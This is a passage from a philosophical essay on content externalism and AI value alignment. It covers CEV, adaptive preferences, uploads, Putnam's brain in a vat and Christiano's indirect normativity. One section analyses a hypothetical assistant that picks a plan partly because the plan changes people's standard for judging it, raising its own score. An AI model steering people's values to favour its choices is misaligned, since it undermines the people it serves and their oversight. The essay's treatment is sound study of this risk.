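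Yudkowsky's discussion of infants shows how much the surroundings contribute. He suggests that an AI that extrapolated only what is in a six-month-old's mind might produce a strange "super-infant" instead of an adult human. The idea that babies should become ordinary people comes from their genes and parents, not from their own psychology. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders whether patterns in a mathematical game will die out. If we let the hunter-gatherer learn enough to care about the game, we may no longer be extrapolating the wishes we began with.

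Yudkowsky's partial answer is that CEV should leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions it hasn't made yet. He also thinks distant future selves should find it easier to stop an action than to demand one. If they would probably care a lot about cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, that is a good reason not to destroy the cheesecakes we have, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with them. For Ruth, this approach would favour plan B, or a trial of plan A that she could easily end. Later in the essay, he moves his rules about influence out of the starting procedure because they might make that procedure too hard to replace, but they still seem sensible when we don't know which content to use.

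### Values from evolution

Another approach is to look for something that stays the same when the environment changes. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) proposes mammalian value systems as a framework for research on the goals of AI systems. More generally, we might say that human values are the dispositions that evolution gave people, including dispositions to develop different preferences in different circumstances.

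Fear of snakes is a simple example of such a disposition. As *Ethics is not geometry* reports, monkeys learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers, yet monkeys raised in laboratories aren't afraid of snakes. What evolution gave them seems to be a rule that produces the fear only after certain experiences. We can call such a rule g and the conditions of upbringing H. Then g(H) is the rule t that a grown person supplies, and the environment still has to be put in:

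u = g(H)(E)

H matters because it changes the brain. If content externalism is true, E matters even when the brain stays the same.

This approach would help predict how children will turn out in new conditions, and it gives people from different cultures something in common. But we can't learn from g which upbringing to use. Ruth's childhood is over, so her H is fixed. Her grandchildren might grow up with companions and want little else, and under g their preferences would count as just as human as hers.

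It is also unclear whether to go by what a disposition evolved to achieve or by what people now want. Our taste for sugar and fat once led to good nutrition. Sexual desire led to children, but most people don't think couples who use contraception are making a mistake. *Ethics is not geometry* argues that no consistent principle explains why we side with the desire in some cases and the evolved purpose in others. If people evolved to want friends because allies helped them survive, a companion that fetches a doctor in an emergency serves that purpose, and one that only flatters Ruth doesn't. But she may have wanted friends whether or not they helped her.

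Evolutionary debunking arguments raise the more basic worry that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines them. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad argue that many approaches to alignment have to deal with these arguments, though they don't settle what AI systems should be aligned with. If the debunking arguments are right, showing that a value evolved may be a reason to doubt it rather than to build it into an AI.

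### Getting used to less

Surroundings can also cause people to form new values. An *adaptive preference* is one that people form by adjusting to what they can get, as the fox in Aesop's fable does when he can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose the assistant chooses plan A, and after three years of seeing hardly anyone, Ruth no longer wants to see her old friends. Losing that desire changes her brain, and so her rule t, whereas a change in what "friend" means might not change either.

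Acquiring a new value isn't always a loss, and the girl who grew up next door to a choir has no reason to regret loving choral singing. Ruth's case is more troubling because she stopped wanting her friends only after the plan had separated her from them. The assistant could test whether she had merely resigned herself to being without them by giving her the chance to see them again. If she became livelier whenever one of them visited, that would be good evidence that she had. If she felt nothing, the assistant would still have to decide whether the wishes she had before the plan should count.

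Both changes can happen at once. Ruth may come to want her old friends less and also to mean something wider by "friend". If the assistant scores plan A only by what Ruth will want and mean afterwards, both changes raise the score, and the assistant has no reason to find out which happened.

### When the assistant changes the standard

So far, p has been the same whichever plan the assistant chooses. But suppose the assistant serves the whole city and is considering plan A for everyone in Ruth's position. If it chooses plan B, most people will go on seeing human friends, and the chance that the new content will be the right one to use is 20 per cent. If it chooses plan A, the chance rises to 90 per cent, because thousands of people will live with companions and talk about them as friends.

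With p at 0.2, plan A would score 3.6, below plan B's 7. But an assistant that takes its own influence into account will use p = 0.9 for plan A, which gives a score of 9.2. It will therefore choose plan A, partly because plan A changes the standard by which people judge the plan. Maximising a score that depends on its own effects is enough to produce this result, even if the assistant deceives no one and doesn't intend to manipulate anyone.

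Yudkowsky noticed a version of this problem in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV looks ahead to what people will value, but the AI's actions will be one of the main influences on the future. He was still working out what order to evaluate things in to avoid an infinite recursion.

The assistant could always use home content, which would remove its incentive to change what people mean. But then it could never respond to a good argument that companions can be friends. It could instead count only the changes people make for good reasons, as Jackman's restriction suggests. To do that, it would have to distinguish good arguments from effective persuasion, including its own.

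A third possibility is to score both plans with the credence the assistant would have had if its choice made no difference to how people use the word. In Ruth's city, this might mean using 0.2 for both plans and choosing plan B. But it is hard to work out what people would have meant without the AI's influence. If the assistant imagines the city with no AI systems, there are no artificial companions to call friends. If it imagines the companions but not its own advice, it still includes any influence their makers had on the word.

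## What an uploaded person would value

Ruth moved to a city where people used one word differently. Uploading would replace everything around a person but leave the workings of the brain as they were. An *upload* is a software emulation of a particular person's brain, which engineers would make by scanning the brain and running a model of it on a computer. If values depend only on what is in the head, an accurate upload should value whatever the person valued, wherever it runs. If they also depend on surroundings or history, what the upload values may depend on what it is connected to and how it came to exist.

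Suppose Hanna has spent thirty years restoring a beech wood, and cares for its own sake that the wood thrives. Three emulations have the same internal organisation as her brain:

- *The robot.* Engineers scan Hanna and connect the emulation to a robot body, which walks to the wood the next morning.
- *The resident.* Engineers scan Hanna and run the emulation in a simulated world, where it finds a wood that looks exactly like hers.
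- *The newcomer.* Nobody scans Hanna. A program that generates brain designs at random happens to produce one that matches hers, and somebody starts it running in the same simulated world. It seems to remember thirty years of work in a wood.

A computer isn't a physical duplicate of a brain, so internalists can treat these emulations as Hanna's duplicates only if what matters inside a thinker is how the parts work together, not what they are made of. Chalmers accepts this, and we can assume it for now.

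### What each view predicts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* distinguishes two claims. *Singular* externalism is about thoughts of particular things, such as Hanna's wood, and *general* externalism is about thoughts of kinds, such as beeches. Someone can accept either without the other. General externalists may emphasise the trees a person has dealt with, the speakers around them, or a history of selection and learning. For each view, the table shows what the emulation would care about when it starts running and what might change later.

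| View | The robot | The resident | The newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular externalism | Hanna's wood | Hanna's wood, not the simulated one | No particular wood, until it gets to know one |
| General externalism, physical | Beeches | Beeches, but perhaps simulated ones after long residence | Simulated beeches, once it has dealt with some |
| General externalism, social | What Hanna's community calls beeches | The same, unless it joins a community with another usage | What the speakers it joins call beeches |
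| Historical theories | Beeches, if a copy inherits its original's history | The same, though new learning may change it | Nothing at first |
| Internalism | The same narrow content as Hanna | The same narrow content as Hanna | The same narrow content as Hanna |

The newcomer is like Davidson's Swampman, who also matched a real person by coincidence. The robot and the resident are different, because a scanner copied their states from Hanna. On Millikan's approach, this copying probably lets them inherit the functions of Hanna's states. The implications of Dretske's approach are less clear, since Hanna did the learning and the emulations have so far learned nothing.

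Singular externalism implies that people can be confident they are thinking about a particular thing when no such thing exists. The newcomer's wish that "my wood" should thrive is an example. The newcomer's apparent memories don't come from any actual wood, so nothing that happens to any wood could fulfil or frustrate the wish.

Internalists can agree about that. On Chalmers's account, Hanna and the newcomer should draw the same conclusions from the same complete story about their situation. If they accepted the story "a program generated you yesterday, and your memories are false", both should conclude that the wood they remember never existed. The two sides agree about whether anyone can give the newcomer what it wants, though they disagree about whether it wants what Hanna wants.

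### A brain that was always in a vat

In 1981 Putnam asked what a brain could think about if it had spent its whole existence in a vat. A machine stimulates the brain just as a body would, so the brain has experiences that seem to be of trees, and it has a word "tree". Putnam supposed that the machinery arose by chance, so no one who had seen a tree programmed it.

Putnam argued that the word "tree", as used by the brain in the vat, would not refer to trees. In his view, nobody can refer to trees without some causal contact with trees or with things in terms of which one could describe them, and the brain has had neither. If its word refers to anything, it must be something in the brain's own situation. He suggested three candidates: trees in the image, the electrical impulses that cause its tree experiences, and the features of the program that produce those impulses.

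Putnam concluded that "we are brains in a vat" would be false if a lifelong vat-dweller said it, because the speaker's word "vat" would refer to something like vats in the image, and the speaker isn't in one of those. Philosophers disagree about whether this proves that we are not in vats ourselves. Anthony Brueckner objected that people who don't know whether they are in a vat don't know which meaning their own words have, so they can't assume the ordinary one. But only Putnam's premise about reference matters for what a vat-dweller values.

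Suppose we found such a brain and learned that it cared about what it called trees. On Putnam's view, we would have to look after something in the machinery to give it what it wanted, and planting an oak next to the vat would not help.

Thomas Nagel thought the argument only replaces one worry with another. A vat-dweller can't think that it is in a vat, but it can still think, "Perhaps I cannot even think the truth of what I am". Joshua Thorpe and Crispin Wright add that this thought needs only very general concepts, such as logic, thinking, reference and importance. A vat-dweller could therefore want not to be cut off from something of enormous significance. That wish would concern our world, even though the vat-dweller has no concept of any particular thing that we have and it lacks.

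Putnam's stipulation about chance would not hold for an emulation that people built. Programmers who modelled simulated trees on real ones would give the inhabitants some indirect contact with real trees. If they also talked to the inhabitants in English, the inhabitants might join our speech community, as Izzy does from his sensory deprivation chamber. So an artificial person whom a company designed from scratch would probably be less isolated than the newcomer.

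### Why an upload is different

By contrast, the thoughts of a brain moved to a vat last night would keep their contents "at least for a while" by the usual externalist standards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. That could be several days or much longer. If the brain thought "I have hands" during that time, it would be thinking about hands, and it would be wrong.

The resident has the concepts Hanna acquired outside the simulation, so when it hopes that the wood has survived the winter, its hope is about the real wood. If a storm flattened every beech there while the resident walked contentedly under simulated ones, the resident would not have what it wanted.

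The resident's general concepts might change after long residence, as in other cases of slow switching. But uploads, unlike travellers to Twin Earth, can run at different speeds, which raises the question of whether the change depends on the upload's own time or on time outside. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would live through thirty years in eleven days. If concepts change because of a thinker's dealings with new things and new speakers, then presumably the thinker's own time matters. A fast upload's word "beech" could then change its meaning while an engineer was away for a fortnight.

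The change isn't inevitable. Unlike Oscar, who doesn't know he has been moved, the resident may know exactly where it is. It could keep "beech" for the trees it planted and call the others "sim-beeches", just as people who emigrate often learn a new usage without forgetting the old one. Letters from people outside would help it keep the distinction. The robot has the least reason to change, because it deals with the same trees and neighbours as Hanna did.

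### Are simulated trees good enough?

Chalmers argues, most fully in his book *Reality+* (2022), that the objects in a simulation are real. A simulated beech is a digital object, made of structured data rather than wood, that affects other digital objects and anyone who encounters it. If someone who has always lived in the simulation says "there is a tree", she is right, because her word "tree" refers to digital trees.

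Chalmers agrees with Putnam about reference, but his account makes life in the vat sound much better, because most of the vat-dweller's beliefs are true and many of its desires are satisfied. If he is right, a lifelong resident who cares about her garden does have a garden, and so does the newcomer once it has been gardening for a year or two.

His reply is less helpful for an upload that once lived outside the simulation. Chalmers accepts that people who had recently entered a simulation without knowing it would have many false beliefs about their surroundings. Similarly, the resident's digital wood can be real without being the wood it cares about. We could apply Woodling's test by telling the resident the whole truth about both woods. An upload that had wanted a pleasant place to walk would be satisfied, but one that shared Hanna's attachment would ask what had happened to the beeches.

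Some values are unaffected by uploading. Chalmers points out that a virtual calculator is a real calculator because it calculates. Similarly, an upload that proves a theorem in a simulation has proved the theorem, and one that befriends another upload has a friend, assuming that uploads have minds. A wish to protect whales is different, because there are no whales in the simulation to protect. So for values about particular things and natural kinds, Chalmers's reply gives the upload something new to value, but doesn't show that it already has what it valued before.

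But the resident may come to want the new object. If its word "beech" eventually refers to digital beeches, its general wish for beeches to flourish will be easy to satisfy, and whoever runs the simulation will find it less work to wait for that change in meaning than to look after a real wood. Its attachment to one particular wood is less likely to disappear this way. The resident might come to care about both woods, as Maria would care about both girls after the kidnapping.

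### One daughter, two mothers

Now suppose Hanna has a ten-year-old daughter, Mia, and the scan leaves Hanna unharmed. On Tuesday morning both Hanna and the robot wake up thinking "I want my daughter to thrive" and "I want to live with her."

The first wish is about the same girl in both cases. The robot never gave birth to anyone, but its memories of Mia came, through the scanner, from Hanna's dealings with her, and a singular externalist can say that this is enough to make the wish about Mia. If the robot learned what it was, it would presumably go on worrying about her. This suggests that "my daughter" doesn't mean "the girl I gave birth to" in its wish, because the wish would then be about nobody.

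The second wish differs because each of them wants to live with Mia herself. Suppose each gives 10 points to Mia's thriving and 4 points to living with her.

| Outcome | Score for Hanna | Score for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mia thrives and lives with Hanna | 14 | 10 |
| Mia thrives and lives with the robot | 10 | 14 |
| Mia thrives and lives with both | 14 | 14 |
| Mia is miserable and lives with both | 4 | 4 |

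Both prefer any outcome in which Mia thrives to any in which she doesn't, so they would work together to get her out of danger, but they might then fight over custody. A scan at the moment of waking wouldn't reveal this conflict, because the two minds match. Even an internalist needs to know whose wish it is, as with Alice's stomach.

If Hanna's copy were the resident instead, it might find a simulated girl waiting at home. She could be a real person, if simulated people can have minds, but the copy would be a parent who had been given a duplicate of Mia, not Mia herself.

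### Can an emulation stand in for its original?

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) bases a plan for safe AI on the hope that uploaded copies of people would mostly want the same things as the originals. It starts from the existence proof that a faster emulation of a person would be a more capable agent with goals close to that person's. It then distinguishes four claims.

- *Weak upload sufficiency.* A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original.
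- *Strong upload sufficiency.* An emulation can be almost perfectly aligned with its original, and can even act purely as an agent of what the original wanted before the upload.
- *Weak upload necessity.* It is very hard in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with someone unless it contains an emulation of that person.
- *Strong upload necessity.* No successor can be perfectly aligned with someone unless it is an emulation of that person.

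The author is confident that weak sufficiency holds, thinks strong sufficiency approximately holds for some people but not all, and finds strong necessity reasonably plausible.

Hanna's robot probably satisfies weak sufficiency, since it remembers being her. Strong sufficiency requires much more. To act as Hanna's agent, the robot would have to want Hanna to live with Mia and stop wanting to live with Mia itself. Hanna never had a wish like that, so this change would make the robot serve her better but also make it a less accurate copy of her.

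The post's answer is that it must be possible to "re-center" a person's values on the emulation. The author wants to solve mathematical problems personally for the next ten thousand years, not just have someone solve them, but could apparently count an emulation's work as fulfilling much of that wish. For Hanna, re-centring might mean counting the robot's life with Mia as her own. Every outcome in which Mia thrives and lives with either Hanna or the robot would then score 14 for both. Few parents seem likely to accept this, and the author concedes that re-centring can fail for highly indexical values.

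Strong necessity looks doubtful for values at the other extreme. If Hanna wants the wood to thrive and doesn't mind who looks after it, a good forester could give her what she wants without emulating her. According to the post, something similar might be true of a completely selfless altruist, although even altruists would probably each build a slightly different ideal world.

Several commenters worried that an upload's values would drift. One had held different values ten years earlier and expected a copy running much faster to diverge quickly. The author replied that people usually endorse such changes. The commenter answered that this is largely because they judge the changes by their new values. In the post, the author predicts that an emulation would drift without countermeasures and would have to keep studying its original to stay aligned. If externalism is right, comparing the two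 minds might not be enough, because the resident's word "beech" could come to refer to something else however closely its brain matched Hanna's.

Another commenter raised a metaethical problem: there may be facts about how people should turn their vague feelings into definite preferences, and an emulation might be unable or disinclined to discover them. It could then be a worse guide to someone's values than some other sort of AI. The author thought it would be enough if some uploads discovered these facts or built something that could. A third objection was that a faithful upload of an amoral person would be a powerful amoral agent. The author replied that there should be many uploads, who could enforce norms on one another as people do now.

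A program would learn to imitate a person from their behaviour and from recordings of their brain, so the plan doesn't depend on a perfect scanner. The designers would gradually make the task harder by giving the program increasingly out-of-date recordings. In a later note, the author wrote that the biggest obstacle was ensuring that the data "entirely screened off" the external world, so that the program had to predict only the person. One commenter preferred to let an AI model the whole world and then extract the person from that model. The AI could then predict how the person would judge some distant part of the world if they had accurate beliefs about it, and track how their mind changed as they dealt with their surroundings. The author agreed that this might work but expected it to be technically harder.

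Externalists have a reason to side with the commenter. Screening off the surroundings is a sensible way to learn the rule t, but t yields a utility function only when combined with E. If the designers discard the information about which wood Hanna worked in, the emulation will still love "the wood", but it may be impossible for anyone, including the emulation, to find out which wood that is.

### A person thinking alone in a box

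An older proposal makes isolation part of the definition of value. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) describes a goal for an AI that depends on what a modelled human would decide after very long reflection. Christiano didn't think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that wasn't obviously terrible.

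In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, H is a mathematical model of one person's brain, and T is an idealised computer with unlimited power. The modelled person thinks for as long as necessary with T's help, and the process eventually outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. The AI can reason about what the number would probably be without running the process, just as people can reason about what they will think tomorrow.

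Christiano expected that one of the person's first steps would be to use T to create a pleasant place to work and a community. Its members could be copies of the person, emulations of others, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. The person would also soon realise, from having an apparently infinite computer, that the situation was hypothetical. Christiano remarked that this might change the person's view of how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

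Critics thought the proposal hid the hard questions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* points out that someone has to choose whose brain to model, at what age, in what environment and for how long. The body matters too, because hunger makes people less charitable, but a model of a person who could never be hungry might lose part of what makes people sympathise with suffering. In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, a commenter suspected that people's fundamental norms leave most of their moral views open, and that their environment, especially the status games they play, determines many of them. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* criticises the proposal for leaving simulated people to extrapolate values without saying how anyone should do it.

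Suppose that H is a model of Hanna's brain. At the start, its words "people" and "beech" should refer to the same things as Hanna's, even though nobody runs the model. Similarly, when we ask what Hanna would have said if she had stayed at home yesterday, we take her words to mean what they actually mean.

But the modelled Hanna may spend centuries among simulated people, and by the end her word "people" might refer mainly to them. If she then decided that people should flourish, the AI might have no reason to do anything for us. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that if the simulated people concluded that selfish values were correct, they might get the AI to value them and not the biological humans outside. Slow switching could have the same result even if the simulated people were unselfish and intended no change.

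Another commenter doubted that a self-contained model could be enough, and thought that "the process of making observations has to be part of the solution". For example, with unlimited computing power, the modelled Hanna could simulate every world that fits her memories. In some of them, her wood would contain a different species that looks just like beech, and she couldn't tell which of these worlds was ours.

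Designers could give her data from outside, such as photographs of the wood and an analysis of the trees' DNA. This would rule out many of the wrong worlds, and a steady supply of news might also stop her concepts from changing. But it would only partly solve the problem, because a mathematical definition can include the data but not the fact that they came from a particular wood. A duplicate wood on another planet could have produced exactly the same data.

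The modelled Hanna would help more by specifying a rule than a finished utility function. She might decide that the AI should protect whatever wood her memories came from. This rule is t, and the AI, which operates in our world and can investigate Hanna's past, would supply E. This works only if the modelled Hanna remembers that her words came from somewhere else and takes care to refer to the things that first gave them their content.

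Christiano later wrote in *What is paul-boxing?* that the box "was never necessary". He thought designers should use a definition of a mind, or language, only to define value indirectly, with an instruction like "do whatever it is that people want", and that the AI should ask people when the time comes. This removes most of the problem of isolation if those people live in the real world. But they will answer with the concepts they have by then, so an AI that has changed their surroundings may also have changed what their answers mean.

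### Would an upload want anything?

So far we have assumed that an emulation has desires. Enthusiasts of brain emulation often suggest that a *connectome*, a wiring diagram of the connections between neurons, would be enough to reproduce a person's psychology. Mandelbaum doubts that this sort of emulation, the most commonly proposed, would have desires, and in *Everything and More* (2022) he considers what it would lack.

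He calls the objection that minds need bodies and surroundings "a small roadblock at most". If a mind includes a body, or a notebook like Otto's, an upload will need a replacement for it. But anyone able to copy a whole brain could easily add equivalents of the senses and limbs, and some objects to interact with.

This seems right about whether an upload could think, but it doesn't settle what the upload's thoughts would be about. Any simulated trees might be enough to keep Hanna's emulation thinking, but only one particular wood would give it what she wanted. Mandelbaum distinguishes the claim that the mind extends beyond the skull from externalism about content, and his argument is about the first claim.

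He thinks chemistry is the more serious obstacle. Dopamine, serotonin and many other substances change how neurons work, and none of them appears in the wiring diagram. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, such substances can affect every neuron and every connection. Drugs can make people sleepy, calm or excited, probably without changing the wiring. So two people with the same wiring could have very different moods and temperaments.

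Mandelbaum thinks this threatens motivation in particular. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and on one serious theory of consciousness, feelings depend on the biological machinery itself. An upload without feelings might then have no desires. It might not even have beliefs, since many philosophers think a state counts as a belief partly because it combines with desires to produce action. Such uploads would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to control.

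The argument assumes that desires have to involve feelings, which not everyone accepts. If a desire is a state whose function is to produce action, an upload could want things without feeling anything. But the point about chemistry holds on almost any theory of desire. If dopamine affects what people are motivated to do, a model without it could get their desires wrong. For example, an emulation might remember every path through Hanna's wood but have no inclination to walk there.

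Engineers could respond by modelling the chemistry as well. Mandelbaum replies that this gives up the main attraction of brain emulation, which was that we could copy a brain without understanding it or recording every molecule. How much detail an emulation needs is an open empirical question, and it could be far less than every molecule.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, but brain mapping has advanced a good deal since Mandelbaum wrote. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the diagram and predictions of which chemical signal each neuron sends to build a simple simulation of the whole brain. It correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar and that make it start to feed. This is good evidence that wiring can explain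 a lot, but a real fly's response to sugar also depends on how hungry it is, which the simulation did not include.
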